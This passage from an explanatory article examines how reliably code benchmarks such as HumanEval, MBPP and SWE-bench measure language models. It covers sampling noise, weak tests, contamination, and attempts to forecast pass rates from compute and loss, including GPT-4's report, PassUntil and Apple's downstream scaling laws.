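Loss falls at every step. HumanEval appears to stall at around 1.1 billion parameters, while MBPP keeps climbing.

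The size of the benchmark limits what the HumanEval column can show. If its problems are a random sample of all problems of that kind, the standard error of a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 18 percent on 164 problems:

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 164) = 0.030

The standard error is therefore 3 points, and a 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 24 percent. All six scores lie within that interval. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take almost 1,500 problems.

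This calculation overstates the uncertainty when researchers compare two models on the same problems, because both are tested on the same mix of easy and hard ones. The uncertainty then depends on how many problems only one of the models solves. If the 4.4-billion-parameter model solves nine problems that the 1.6-billion one misses, and misses seven that the smaller one solves, the difference is two problems, with a standard error of about √(9 + 7), or four problems. Even by this method, a measured gain of two problems is consistent with no gain or with a gain of six.

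A straight line fitted to the six HumanEval scores against the logarithm of model size rises by 6.0 points for each tenfold increase in size. Every score is within 1.8 points, or three problems, of the line. The plateau is therefore consistent with slow, steady improvement.

Other results from the same experiment favor steady improvement. With ten attempts per problem, the HumanEval score rose from 29.9 percent at 1.6 billion parameters to 37.2 percent at 4.4 billion. Chen, Hui and colleagues also trained three more versions of each size, which used two, four or eight copies of the input. The average pass@1 scores across all four versions, from the smallest size to the largest, are 15.7, 18.0, 19.4, 18.6, 20.1 and 22.4 percent. The average still dips at the fourth size, but the largest models are clearly ahead.

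The plateau is probably measurement noise, but the shallow slope is probably real. MBPP scores rise by about 19 points for each tenfold increase in model size, three times as fast as HumanEval scores. This version of MBPP has 378 problems, so the standard error is about 2.5 points, and sampling error could not produce the total rise of 18 points. Both sets of scores come from the same models with the same losses, so the rate at which loss falls is not enough to predict how fast a particular benchmark score will rise.

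Sampling more programs per problem would remove only part of the noise. These pass@1 scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so writes one program per problem. Repeated sampling would measure the pass rate on each problem more precisely, but the benchmark would still have only 164 problems. If HumanEval consisted entirely of problems like the three earlier examples, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, about two thirds of the variance in a one-program score would remain however many programs the model wrote.

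Repeated runs also differ. Austin and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters on the original and edited versions of 100 problems. It solved 16 of them in one version but not the other. About five of those 16 had the same description and tests in both versions, so their results differed only because of random sampling, even with 80 programs per problem.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

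A program that passes a benchmark's tests may still be wrong. One MBPP problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every passing solution from the 137-billion-parameter model removed all occurrences. They passed because no test string contained the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model solved 33 of them under the original tests and 29 under the harder ones, so about 12 percent of its apparent successes were wrong.

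EvalPlus applies the same idea to whole benchmarks by generating tests automatically. It creates new inputs partly with a language model and partly by altering existing inputs (*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, 2023). HumanEval+, the resulting benchmark, keeps the original 164 problems but adds roughly 764 tests to each, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). MBPP+ is the corresponding version of MBPP.

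The models trained by Chen, Hui and colleagues show what the stricter tests do to a scaling curve.

| Parameters | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 11.0% | 27.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.7 billion | 15.9% | 13.4% | 30.2% | 26.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 17.7% | 15.9% | 31.5% | 25.7% |
| 1.6 billion | 18.3% | 15.9% | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 18.3% | 15.9% | 40.5% | 34.7% |
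| 4.4 billion | 19.5% | 16.5% | 45.8% | 38.4% |

The extra tests reject between 10 and 18 percent of the apparent successes at every model size. They lower the curves but barely change their shape, and the apparent plateau on HumanEval remains. For these models, weak tests are more of a problem for measuring how often the code works than for measuring whether it improves as models grow.

Weak tests may distort scores more when a model has many attempts. DeepMind's researchers took 50 HumanEval problems that a 1-billion-parameter AlphaCode model had solved within 200 samples and read one passing program for each. They judged 30 percent of these programs to be wrong. On hard problems, where a model almost never writes a correct program, the only program that passes may be a wrong one, which would inflate pass@100 more than pass@1.

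In the same check on contest problems, 62 percent of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. DeepMind cut this to 4 percent by generating more tests and removing problems that had too few.

### Leaked problems and practice on similar tasks

A benchmark can also overstate ability if its problems or answers are in the training data. Austin and colleagues searched their training documents for lines from MBPP's reference solutions. Only 32 of the 974 solutions had more than half of their lines in a single document. The search could find only copied lines, so it would have missed a solution with renamed variables. The result also applies only to models trained in 2021, before MBPP was public.

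DeepMind used dates to keep test problems out of AlphaCode's training data. All the training data had appeared online by mid-July 2021, and all the validation and test problems appeared later. LiveCodeBench uses dates in a similar way, but the 511 problems it had in May 2024 could be in the training data of a model built in 2026. Only problems newer than that data can give such a model a clean test.

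Training on problems similar to a benchmark's is harder to rule out, and many developers do it on purpose. To make Codex-S, Chen and colleagues collected about 10,000 problems from contest and interview sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, then discarded any that the 12-billion-parameter Codex could not solve in 100 attempts. Training Codex on the rest raised pass@1 by an average of 6.5 points across model sizes, and pass@100 by 15.1 points. A Codex-S model matched ordinary Codex models with ten to a hundred times as many parameters.

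Austin and colleagues found that fine-tuning their models on just 374 MBPP problems raised the share of test problems solved by about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. So few examples could hardly have taught the models much new programming, and may mainly have taught them what kind of answer the benchmark expects.

If every model in a family is trained on the same benchmark-like problems, scores rise across the family, and researchers can still study how they change with size. Comparisons between families are less reliable. Chen, Hui and colleagues list HumanEval scores for published models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, ranging from 6.7 percent for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 36.0 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. This 29-point gap is more than four times the gain their own models made from an eightfold increase in size. Alibaba trained its model on nine times as many tokens as Google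 did, and neither company has released its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from general skill and how much from training on similar problems.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Researchers still use HumanEval and MBPP for controlled experiments, often with the EvalPlus tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* used HumanEval+ in September 2026 to compare ways of wording a prompt. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) used both HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The problems are useful for scaling experiments because they are short and take little compute to run, and because small models can solve some of them. However, they are too easy to measure much about the best models.

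To test leading models, developers turned to larger software tasks. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they announced new models. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

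The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected working solutions. Those flawed problems were at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If no ordinary correct solution could pass their tests, a model could score at most about 84 percent without cheating, only 3 points above the record. Scores were therefore levelling off at least partly because of the tests.

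OpenAI also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated because models had trained on its problems and solutions. Contamination raises scores while faulty tests lower them, so the final percentage may overstate or understate a model's ability. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, were broken.

These changes make it hard to build a long scaling curve. HumanEval can distinguish small models, but leading models score near its maximum, and small models score zero on benchmarks hard enough for leading ones. Joining results from two benchmarks does not solve this, because their slopes can differ as much as those of HumanEval and MBPP.

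### Which benchmarks give usable trends

Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured how well 30 benchmarks separate real differences between models from random variation. They define signal as the largest difference in score between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. A model barely changes between these checkpoints, so most of the change in its score is random.

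They compared pass@1 with bits per byte on the gold reference, a form of loss. The ratios in the table come from models with about a billion parameters, trained on 25 collections of text. Decision accuracy measures how well models with 150 million parameters rank those collections.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, pass@1 | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, pass@1 | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
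|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 5.5 | 27.4 | 66.0% | 96.3% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MBPP+ | 1.7 | 30.8 | 62.7% | 93.0% |

Bits per byte is far less noisy than pass@1 on all four benchmarks. Ranking by small models' pass@1 scores put 63 to 74 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Stricter tests made the rankings slightly less reliable, probably because small models pass them so rarely.

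Heineman and colleagues compared bits per byte in small models with bits per byte in large ones, and did the same for pass@1. The accuracy of 93 to 96 percent therefore shows that the ranking by loss on reference solutions is stable as models grow. It does not show that this ranking matches the ranking by pass@1.

Which benchmark is most useful also depends on the models. Heineman and colleagues repeated the pass@1 measurement with larger models. They measured noise across the last 30 checkpoints of the institute's OLMo 2 models, and signal across other models trained with similar compute.

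| OLMo 2 model | HumanEval signal | HumanEval noise | HumanEval ratio | MBPP signal | MBPP noise | MBPP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.452 | 0.124 | 3.6 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.9 |
| 7 billion | 0.395 | 0.063 | 6.3 | 0.382 | 0.075 | 5.1 |
| 13 billion | 0.314 | 0.061 | 5.2 | 0.255 | 0.057 | 4.5 |
| 32 billion | 0.117 | 0.037 | 3.2 | 0.167 | 0.047 | 3.6 |

Heineman and colleagues compared models trained with equal compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, the MBPP score varied by 25 percent of its own value from one checkpoint to the next, which was more than the biggest difference between models. MBPP gave the clearer trend at similar sizes in the Python-trained family, but those models had trained only on code and were compared across sizes. A benchmark can be good for comparing models of different sizes but poor for comparing models trained with equal compute, or the reverse.

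By 32 billion parameters, the noise on HumanEval had fallen, but the differences between models had shrunk even more. The benchmark was saturating, so its scores had become less useful for comparing models.

Noise also limits what we can conclude from a successful forecast. Using models with at most about a billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues forecast the pass@1 of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The error was 9 percent of the true score on HumanEval, 24 percent on MBPP, 30 percent on HumanEval+ and 40 percent on MBPP+. Another set of forecasts for the same model in the same study was off by 24 percent on HumanEval but only 3.9 percent on HumanEval+. The model's HumanEval+ score varied by 4.5 percent between its last checkpoints, so the 3.9 percent error was partly luck.

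## Forecasting pass rates from training compute

Before paying for a large training run, a developer wants to know how well the finished model will code. Loss is only a means of predicting this, so some researchers skip it and fit a curve directly from training compute to pass rate. They still face pass rates too low to measure, benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems, and noise. They have handled these difficulties by choosing which problems to count and how to average them, so two forecasts of "HumanEval performance" can refer to quite different quantities.

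### GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI built training methods meant to behave the same way at every scale and used forecasts to check that they did.

The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own codebase, which was not in the training data. The formula was a power law with a floor:

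L(C) = a · C^b + c

C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results from the run. On the published chart, the actual final loss lies almost exactly on the fitted curve.

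Suppose a small model has a loss of 1.2, of which 0.7 is irreducible, and b is −0.1. With 10,000 times the compute, the reducible part shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, so the forecast loss is 0.90. If the irreducible loss were actually 0.75 and b stayed the same, the forecast would be 0.93. An error of 0.05 in the irreducible loss therefore changes the forecast by only about 0.03, even with this large an increase in compute.

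This is a harder test than backtesting, because the target model did not exist when the researchers fitted the curve. It also spans a factor of 10,000 in compute, compared with 333 for the Delphi models. Outsiders can see that the forecast worked, but they can't repeat it, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute and did not publish the values of a, b and c or a figure for the error.

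### The HumanEval forecast

The second forecast was of pass rates, from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI found that an approximate power law held for the mean log pass rate:

−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

E_P means the average over a set P of problems. The exponent k is a fitted constant, not the number of attempts in pass@k. For each small model, the researchers estimate the pass rate on every problem and average the logarithms of those rates. Pass rates are below 1, so this average is negative, and the minus sign makes it positive. They then fit the power law and extend it to GPT-4's compute.

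For example, suppose the negative mean log pass rate is 3.0 for a model trained with 1/1,000 of the target's compute, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.6. After three tenfold increases, at the target's compute, it is 0.65. The corresponding pass rate rises from 5 percent to 52 percent.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a model never solves makes its whole average meaningless. OpenAI therefore used only combinations of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once within a large sample budget, whose size it does not give. Rarely solved problems also add noise. If a model would succeed twice on average within the budget but happens to succeed once, the estimated log pass rate is too low by 0.69.

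OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems for this reason and divided the other 149 into six buckets (about 25 problems each, if they were equal in size) according to how well smaller models did on them. The company registered its forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training began.

The published chart covers only the third-easiest bucket, for which the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI gives no error figures for any of the six buckets.

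Sorting the problems by smaller models' results kept anyone from arranging the buckets to suit GPT-4. But the plotted bucket was a favorable case, because its problems were hard enough to leave room for improvement and easy enough for several smaller models to have measurable pass rates. OpenAI hypothesized that the same relationship holds for every HumanEval problem, but the forecasts could not test this for the 15 problems they left out. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

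The report does not explain the miss on the easiest problems. One possibility is that the formula has no floor, so it assumes pass rates will approach 100 percent. Faulty tests or vague descriptions could keep a strong model at 97 percent indefinitely. Near 100 percent, the logarithm magnifies such small shortfalls. A pass rate of 99 percent gives a value of 0.010, while 97 percent gives 0.030.

### Mean log pass rate and the headline score

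GPT-4's published HumanEval score is 67.0 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not forecast GPT-4's score, which is an ordinary average over problems. The following table uses invented pass rates on two problems to show how much the two kinds of average can differ.

| Pass rates | Ordinary average | Mean log pass rate | Corresponding pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.455 | −2.36 | 0.095 |
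| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | −2.31 | 0.099 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.095 and 0.095 | 0.095 | −2.35 | 0.095 |

The last column is e raised to the mean log pass rate, which is the geometric mean of the two rates. The first and last rows have almost the same mean log pass rate, but the ordinary average is nearly five times as high in the first. A mean log pass rate of −2.36 could therefore belong to a model that would solve a tenth of the problems or to one that would solve almost half.

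The geometric mean is also more sensitive than the ordinary average to improvement on hard problems. The model gets better at the easy problem between the first and second rows, and at the hard one between the first and third. Both changes raise the ordinary average by 0.045, but the geometric mean barely changes when the model improves on the easy problem and triples when it improves on the hard one.

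Forecasting the mean log pass rate still makes mathematical sense. If −log(pass rate) on each problem follows a power law in compute, as the chain calculation suggests, and all the problems share one exponent, then the average of −log(pass rate) follows a power law with the same exponent, and only the constant in front differs. The logarithm of the ordinary average pass rate need not keep that exponent, which is why the benchmark in the earlier invented example had an apparent exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.30.

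When the pass rates in a bucket are close together, their ordinary average and geometric mean are nearly equal. For pass rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.35 and the geometric mean is 0.346. One could therefore convert the six bucket forecasts into approximate averages and add them up. That total would omit the 15 hardest problems, which make up 9 percent of the benchmark, so the forecast of the headline score could be off by as much as 9 points even if every bucket forecast were perfect. OpenAI reports no such calculation. Its result is good evidence that pass rates on problems of similar difficulty scale predictably, but only indirect evidence that the headline score does.

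### Sampling until a program passes

OpenAI released too little detail for others to build on, so Hu and colleagues set out to do an open version of the experiment. Their method, PassUntil, handles very low pass rates by varying the number of samples per problem. For each problem, they sample programs until r have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K programs, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Easy problems need only a few samples, so most of the computing goes to hard ones. For HumanEval, they stopped at 10,000 programs if a problem remained unsolved.

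Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable, but it is too high on average. With r = 1 and a true pass rate of 1 percent, a success on the first or second program gives an estimate of 100 or 50 percent, and the estimates average 4.7 percent. With r = 2 they average 1.9 percent. This bias may not have affected the HumanEval forecasts much. The pass rates the paper prints for two HumanEval problems are all whole multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that the researchers drew a fixed 1,600 programs for each problem.

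They trained two series of seven models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. One series trained only on code, 30 percent of it Python, and the other on a mixture of code and text. For each series they fitted the law from the chain calculation to the six smaller models and used it to forecast the largest:

pass rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. If the law holds, a plot of log(−log(pass rate)) against log N is a straight line.

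The researchers tried the law in two ways. In the first, they averaged the pass rates over all of HumanEval and fitted one curve. In the second, they fitted a curve to each problem, extended each one to 2.4 billion parameters and averaged the forecasts.

| Training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
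| Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |

The single curve was too high by 9 percent for the first series and 21 percent for the second. The separate curves were off by 0.05 percent and 2.9 percent.

Two HumanEval problems show why separate curves helped. On the easier one, the pass rate of the code-only models rose from 0.4 percent at 0.03 billion parameters to 80 percent at 1.5 billion. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three had pass rates of 0.06, 0.19 and 0.81 percent. The first and last measurable points imply exponents of about 0.85 for the easy problem and 0.38 for the hard one. A single curve fitted to their average would follow the easy problem and keep rising at the same pace after that problem's pass rate could rise no further. Hu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's difficulty buckets served the same purpose as separate curves.

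The 0.05 percent figure appears in the paper's abstract, but the same method missed by 2.9 percent on the other series and by 19 percent on a task of naming films from emoji, where the single curve did better. Some of the accuracy was therefore luck. The best forecasts also used the model's loss on the gold reference to estimate pass rates for problems that the small models rarely or never solved.

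More importantly, the forecast extrapolated only a short way. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as the largest model in the fit. The researchers list as a limitation that they did not test models of 10 billion parameters or more.

### Growth faster than the law

The double logarithm also gives a precise test for the "accelerated emergence" described earlier. The plotted points fall on a straight line if the pass rate follows the law, and curve downward more and more steeply if it grows faster than the law predicts.

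Suppose three models increase in size by a constant factor, and the two smaller ones have values of 8 and 6 for −log(pass rate), or pass rates of 0.03 and 0.25 percent. Under the law, the value is multiplied by 0.75 again for the third model, which gives 4.5, or a pass rate of 1.1 percent. If improvement is accelerating and the true value is 3.5, the pass rate is 3.0 percent, nearly three times the forecast. This acceleration can't be detected from the first two models alone.

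Hu and colleagues found such curves on pattern tasks such as rewriting dates like 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Each task had only 20 test questions, and on three of the eight tasks the smallest models failed even with 100,000 samples, which left too few points to classify the curve. The researchers did not try to forecast any of the accelerating curves. HumanEval as a whole followed the law, but performance on particular kinds of programming problem could still accelerate without showing in the average over all 164 problems.

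### A power law for the logarithm of the score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, took on the headline score itself. The researchers, at Apple, proposed that for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters,

−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the model's accuracy on a whole benchmark, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On a coding benchmark, Q is the ordinary pass@1. The right-hand side has the same form as OpenAI's law, but the left-hand side is the logarithm of the average instead of the average of the logarithms. A forecast of Q is therefore a forecast of the score that developers publish, and a few unsolved problems do no harm.

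The formula describes an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model scores 10 percent and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log(Q) by two thirds. Four successive tenfold increases would raise the score to 22, 36, 51 and 63 percent. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is always steepest at a score of 1/e, or 37 percent, and flattens above that. A plain power law for accuracy would not work because it could not curve upward at low compute and downward at high compute, as some of the measured scores did.

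Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to about 350 billion tokens of 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. They fitted the law to runs that used 20 tokens per parameter and between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, then forecast runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than the largest of these. They excluded scores less than 5 percentage points above random guessing from the fit because they were too noisy. PassUntil was designed to measure performance in this low range.

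Two of the 12 benchmarks, HumanEval and LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), test coding. LBPP is the harder of the two, and all the models scored poorly on it. The comparison in the table is with a more flexible formula called a broken power law.

| Benchmark | Power law, average error | Power law, relative error | Broken power law, average error | Broken power law, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
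| HumanEval | 1.7 points | 5.1% | 2.9 points | 8.3% |
| LBPP | 1.5 points | 13.4% | 0.7 points | 6.7% |
| All 12 benchmarks | 2.0 points | 4.7% | 2.5 points | 5.0% |

An error of 1.7 points on HumanEval is about three problems. The relative error is larger on LBPP mainly because scores there were only around 10 percent, compared with about a third on HumanEval.

The law depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web pages with little code, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at the level of random guessing, so there was no curve to fit. They also found that the law becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks. In their tests, the law was more accurate than forecasts that first predict loss and then use it to predict scores.

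### Broken power laws

A broken power law is made of two power laws joined by a smooth bend. The version that Krajewski and colleagues used, which they took from work by Caballero and others, is

Q = a + b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ · f)

When compute is well below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the formula reduces to a power law with exponent c₀. When compute is well above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how gradual the bend is, and a is a limiting score. The formula has six constants to fit, compared with two in the simple law. The extra constants let it describe a curve whose slope changes, but they also let it fit noise.

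Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to all of their HumanEval runs and put the bend at 5.3 × 10^23 operations, 14 times the compute of their largest model. The data therefore contain no visible break, and the formula works as an adjustable S-curve that levels off at a score of 57 percent.

The simple law has a limit of 100 percent. The fitted broken law rises from about 30 percent at 6 × 10^21 operations to 40 percent at the largest run. A simple power law through those two scores predicts 52 percent at ten times the largest run's compute, compared with 51 percent for the broken law. At 1,000 times the compute, the simple law predicts 72 percent and the broken law 56. Both formulas passed the test in the table with modest errors, but that test could not have shown which is more accurate when extrapolating as far as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-4.

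Neither formula is clearly better for code. The simple law was more accurate on HumanEval by about two problems, and the broken law was more accurate on LBPP. The LBPP result seems to depend on the fitting method. In an appendix, Krajewski and colleagues add a maximum achievable score to the simple law, to allow for faulty questions. The fitted maximum was 100 percent for both coding benchmarks, which leaves the law unchanged. But they fitted this version with a different method, and the errors fell to 3.8 percent on HumanEval and 6.2 percent on LBPP. With the new method, the simple law is slightly more accurate than the broken one on LBPP.

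### Model size, data and repeated attempts

Developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Krajewski and colleagues therefore split compute into model size N and training tokens D, as in the 2022 formula for loss but without a floor:

−log(Q) = A / N^α + B / D^β

For HumanEval, the fitted values are A = 2,985, α = 0.37, B = 1,341 and β = 0.30, which predict a score of 41 percent for the largest model. Training with the same compute at 160 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would lower the predicted score to about 38 percent, while using the calculated best ratio of roughly 12 would raise it by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The ratio has little effect on the pass rate unless it is extreme, much as Kaplan and colleagues found for loss. Across all the benchmarks, the formula's error was 6.4 percent on runs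 held out from the fit.

Another extension covers pass@k:

log(−log Q(C, k)) = log A + α · log C + β · log k + δ · log C · log k

Here k is the number of attempts and α is negative. For a given model, training compute C is fixed and the formula reduces to a power law in k, so each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies −log(pass@k) by the same factor. The last term lets that factor depend on C. Krajewski and colleagues added it because, on HumanEval, each doubling reduced −log(pass@k) proportionally more for models trained with more compute.

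They fitted this law to HumanEval runs with fewer than 6 × 10^21 operations and at most 32 attempts. On the remaining data, which had more compute or more attempts, the average error was 2.8 percentage points, a relative error of 7.9 percent. The relative error on the fitted data was already 6.3 percent, so most of the error came from the shape of the formula rather than from extrapolation.

The theoretical argument for the formula is weak. It starts from a lower bound on pass@k, k · q · e^(−kq), where q is the pass rate for one attempt. The bound is close to pass@k only when kq is well below 1. With a pass rate of 10 percent and 32 attempts, pass@k is 97 percent but the bound is 13 percent. The formula is better understood as a convenient description of the measurements. Krajewski and colleagues say that their laws in general have no mechanistic explanation yet.

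### How far ahead the forecasts reached

A forecast's error means little unless we know how far the researchers extrapolated. That distance differs greatly among the three attempts to forecast HumanEval results.

| Study | Quantity forecast | Compute of the target, relative to the largest model or the limit used in the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mean log pass rate in six buckets | At least 1,000 times | Small on the chart, no figure given |
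| Hu and colleagues | Average pass rate | 2.5 times | 0.05 to 21% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Average pass@1 | Up to 6.7 times | 5.1% |

The only long-range forecast predicted the quantity with the best theoretical justification, on problems selected for being measurable, and outsiders cannot check it. Forecasts of the ordinary score can be checked but cover less than one order of magnitude of compute. In backtests on mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues found that forecasts of pass rates from compute were reliable when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target, or one and a half at 10,000 attempts. Nobody has published a comparable test of pass@1 on a coding benchmark over two or three orders of magnitude.

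### Pooling public models

Few research groups can afford to train a series of models of increasing size, and most public model families have only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled about 100 models that others had already released instead of training their own.

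Different families can't simply share one graph of score against compute, because some get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues handle this by putting a small set of capability measures between the two:

capability = θ · log(C) + ν

log-odds of success on a task = β · capability + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for every model. If one family needs ten times as much compute as another to reach any given capability, their scores form two separate curves when plotted against compute but a single curve when plotted against capability. Models from both families can help fit that single curve.

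Ruan and colleagues derived the capability measures from the scores of 77 base models, drawn from 21 families, on eight standard benchmarks, including HumanEval. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The first, close to an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 percent. The second put most weight on mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

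Within each family, the first measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, both for general models and for StarCoder, a family trained on code. The line explained more than 90 percent of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each family has so few models. The programming measure also generally followed a straight line.

Ruan and colleagues use HumanEval scores as an input to their forecasts. They show that coding ability rises regularly with compute within a model family, but they do not test a forecast of a larger model's HumanEval score. Their most relevant forecast was of performance on agent tasks, which a model has to carry out over many steps. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted GPT-4's results accurately and found that programming ability was the main factor. They could do this even though GPT-4's training compute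 is secret, because benchmark scores are enough to place a model on their capability scale.

To forecast a new model family's pass rates from compute, a developer needs θ and ν for that family, which can be estimated only by training several of its models. A new data mixture or training method could change both values. The capability scale will also be distorted for any family trained on problems resembling HumanEval's.

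### The best score a compute budget can buy

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) pooled far more models. For a given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of models fall below after post-training. This score is close to the best that developers have achieved with that much compute, and it depends less than an average would on how skillfully a typical team trained its model.

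They used about 5,000 existing and 2,400 new evaluations of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve to this upper limit as a function of the logarithm of compute. They then tested whether a curve fitted to one period still held in the next, which would mean that about 98 percent of the newer models also fell below it.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that target. Averaged over all six, the S-curve missed by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single constant that did not vary with compute. The check compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so it shows that the curves were fairly stable over time but does not test extrapolation to larger models.

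The clearest exception was a set of hard competition mathematics problems. In a related analysis that used parameter counts instead of compute, the estimated best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 percent at the earliest date in the data to 94 percent at the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. A mathematics forecast based on early models would have been far too low, even if the curve fit those models well.

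None of the six benchmarks involves writing code. Competition mathematics may be the closest to it, because a computer can check the answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models on large numbers of solved problems. If code has behaved in the same way, a curve that predicts pass rate from training compute would go out of date within a few years, even for models of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search for underlying capability measures and found that only the first rose clearly with compute. In the 2024 study, the lesser measures rose too, including the one for programming. The results may differ because of the benchmarks, the models or post-training. The newer data include no coding scores, so they cannot show whether programming ability on its own still tracks compute.

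## Using loss to predict code scores

A curve from compute to pass rate applies to only one family of models. Many researchers therefore forecast in two steps. They fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score, then use the loss predicted by the first curve to predict the score with the second. This method assumes that models with the same loss get about the same score, which is roughly true of models trained on the same data but can be badly wrong for models trained on different data, even if the loss is measured on code.

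### Two curves in a chain

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use these two curves:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

score(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The loss curve is the usual power law in compute with an irreducible loss, E, and the score curve is S-shaped. A model with a very high loss scores b, which is about the score for guessing on a multiple-choice test, and the highest possible score is a + b. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the score curve, and k, which sets the steepness, is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

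Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, use an exponential curve for the second step:

error(L) = ε − k · e^(−γL)

The error is the share of wrong answers, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Accuracy rises faster and faster as loss falls. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, accuracy equals e^(−γL), which is the chain calculation for a problem with one correct program. Gadre and colleagues note this special case but fit all three constants.

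A single training run gives many points for the second curve, the score curve, because every checkpoint saved along the way has both a loss and a score. Only the finished model gives a reliable point for the compute curve, since the loss is too high until the learning rate has finished falling. Magnusson and colleagues therefore fitted the score curve to all the checkpoints and the compute curve to finished models only.

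### How errors in the loss grow

A small error in the forecast loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a benchmark score follows the curve 1 / (1 + e^(12(L − 0.75))), where L is the loss in nats. If the true loss is 0.75 and the forecast is 0.02 nats too high, the predicted score is about 44% instead of 50%.

| True loss | Forecast loss | True score | Forecast score | Error in points | Relative error in score |
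|---|---|---|---|---|---|
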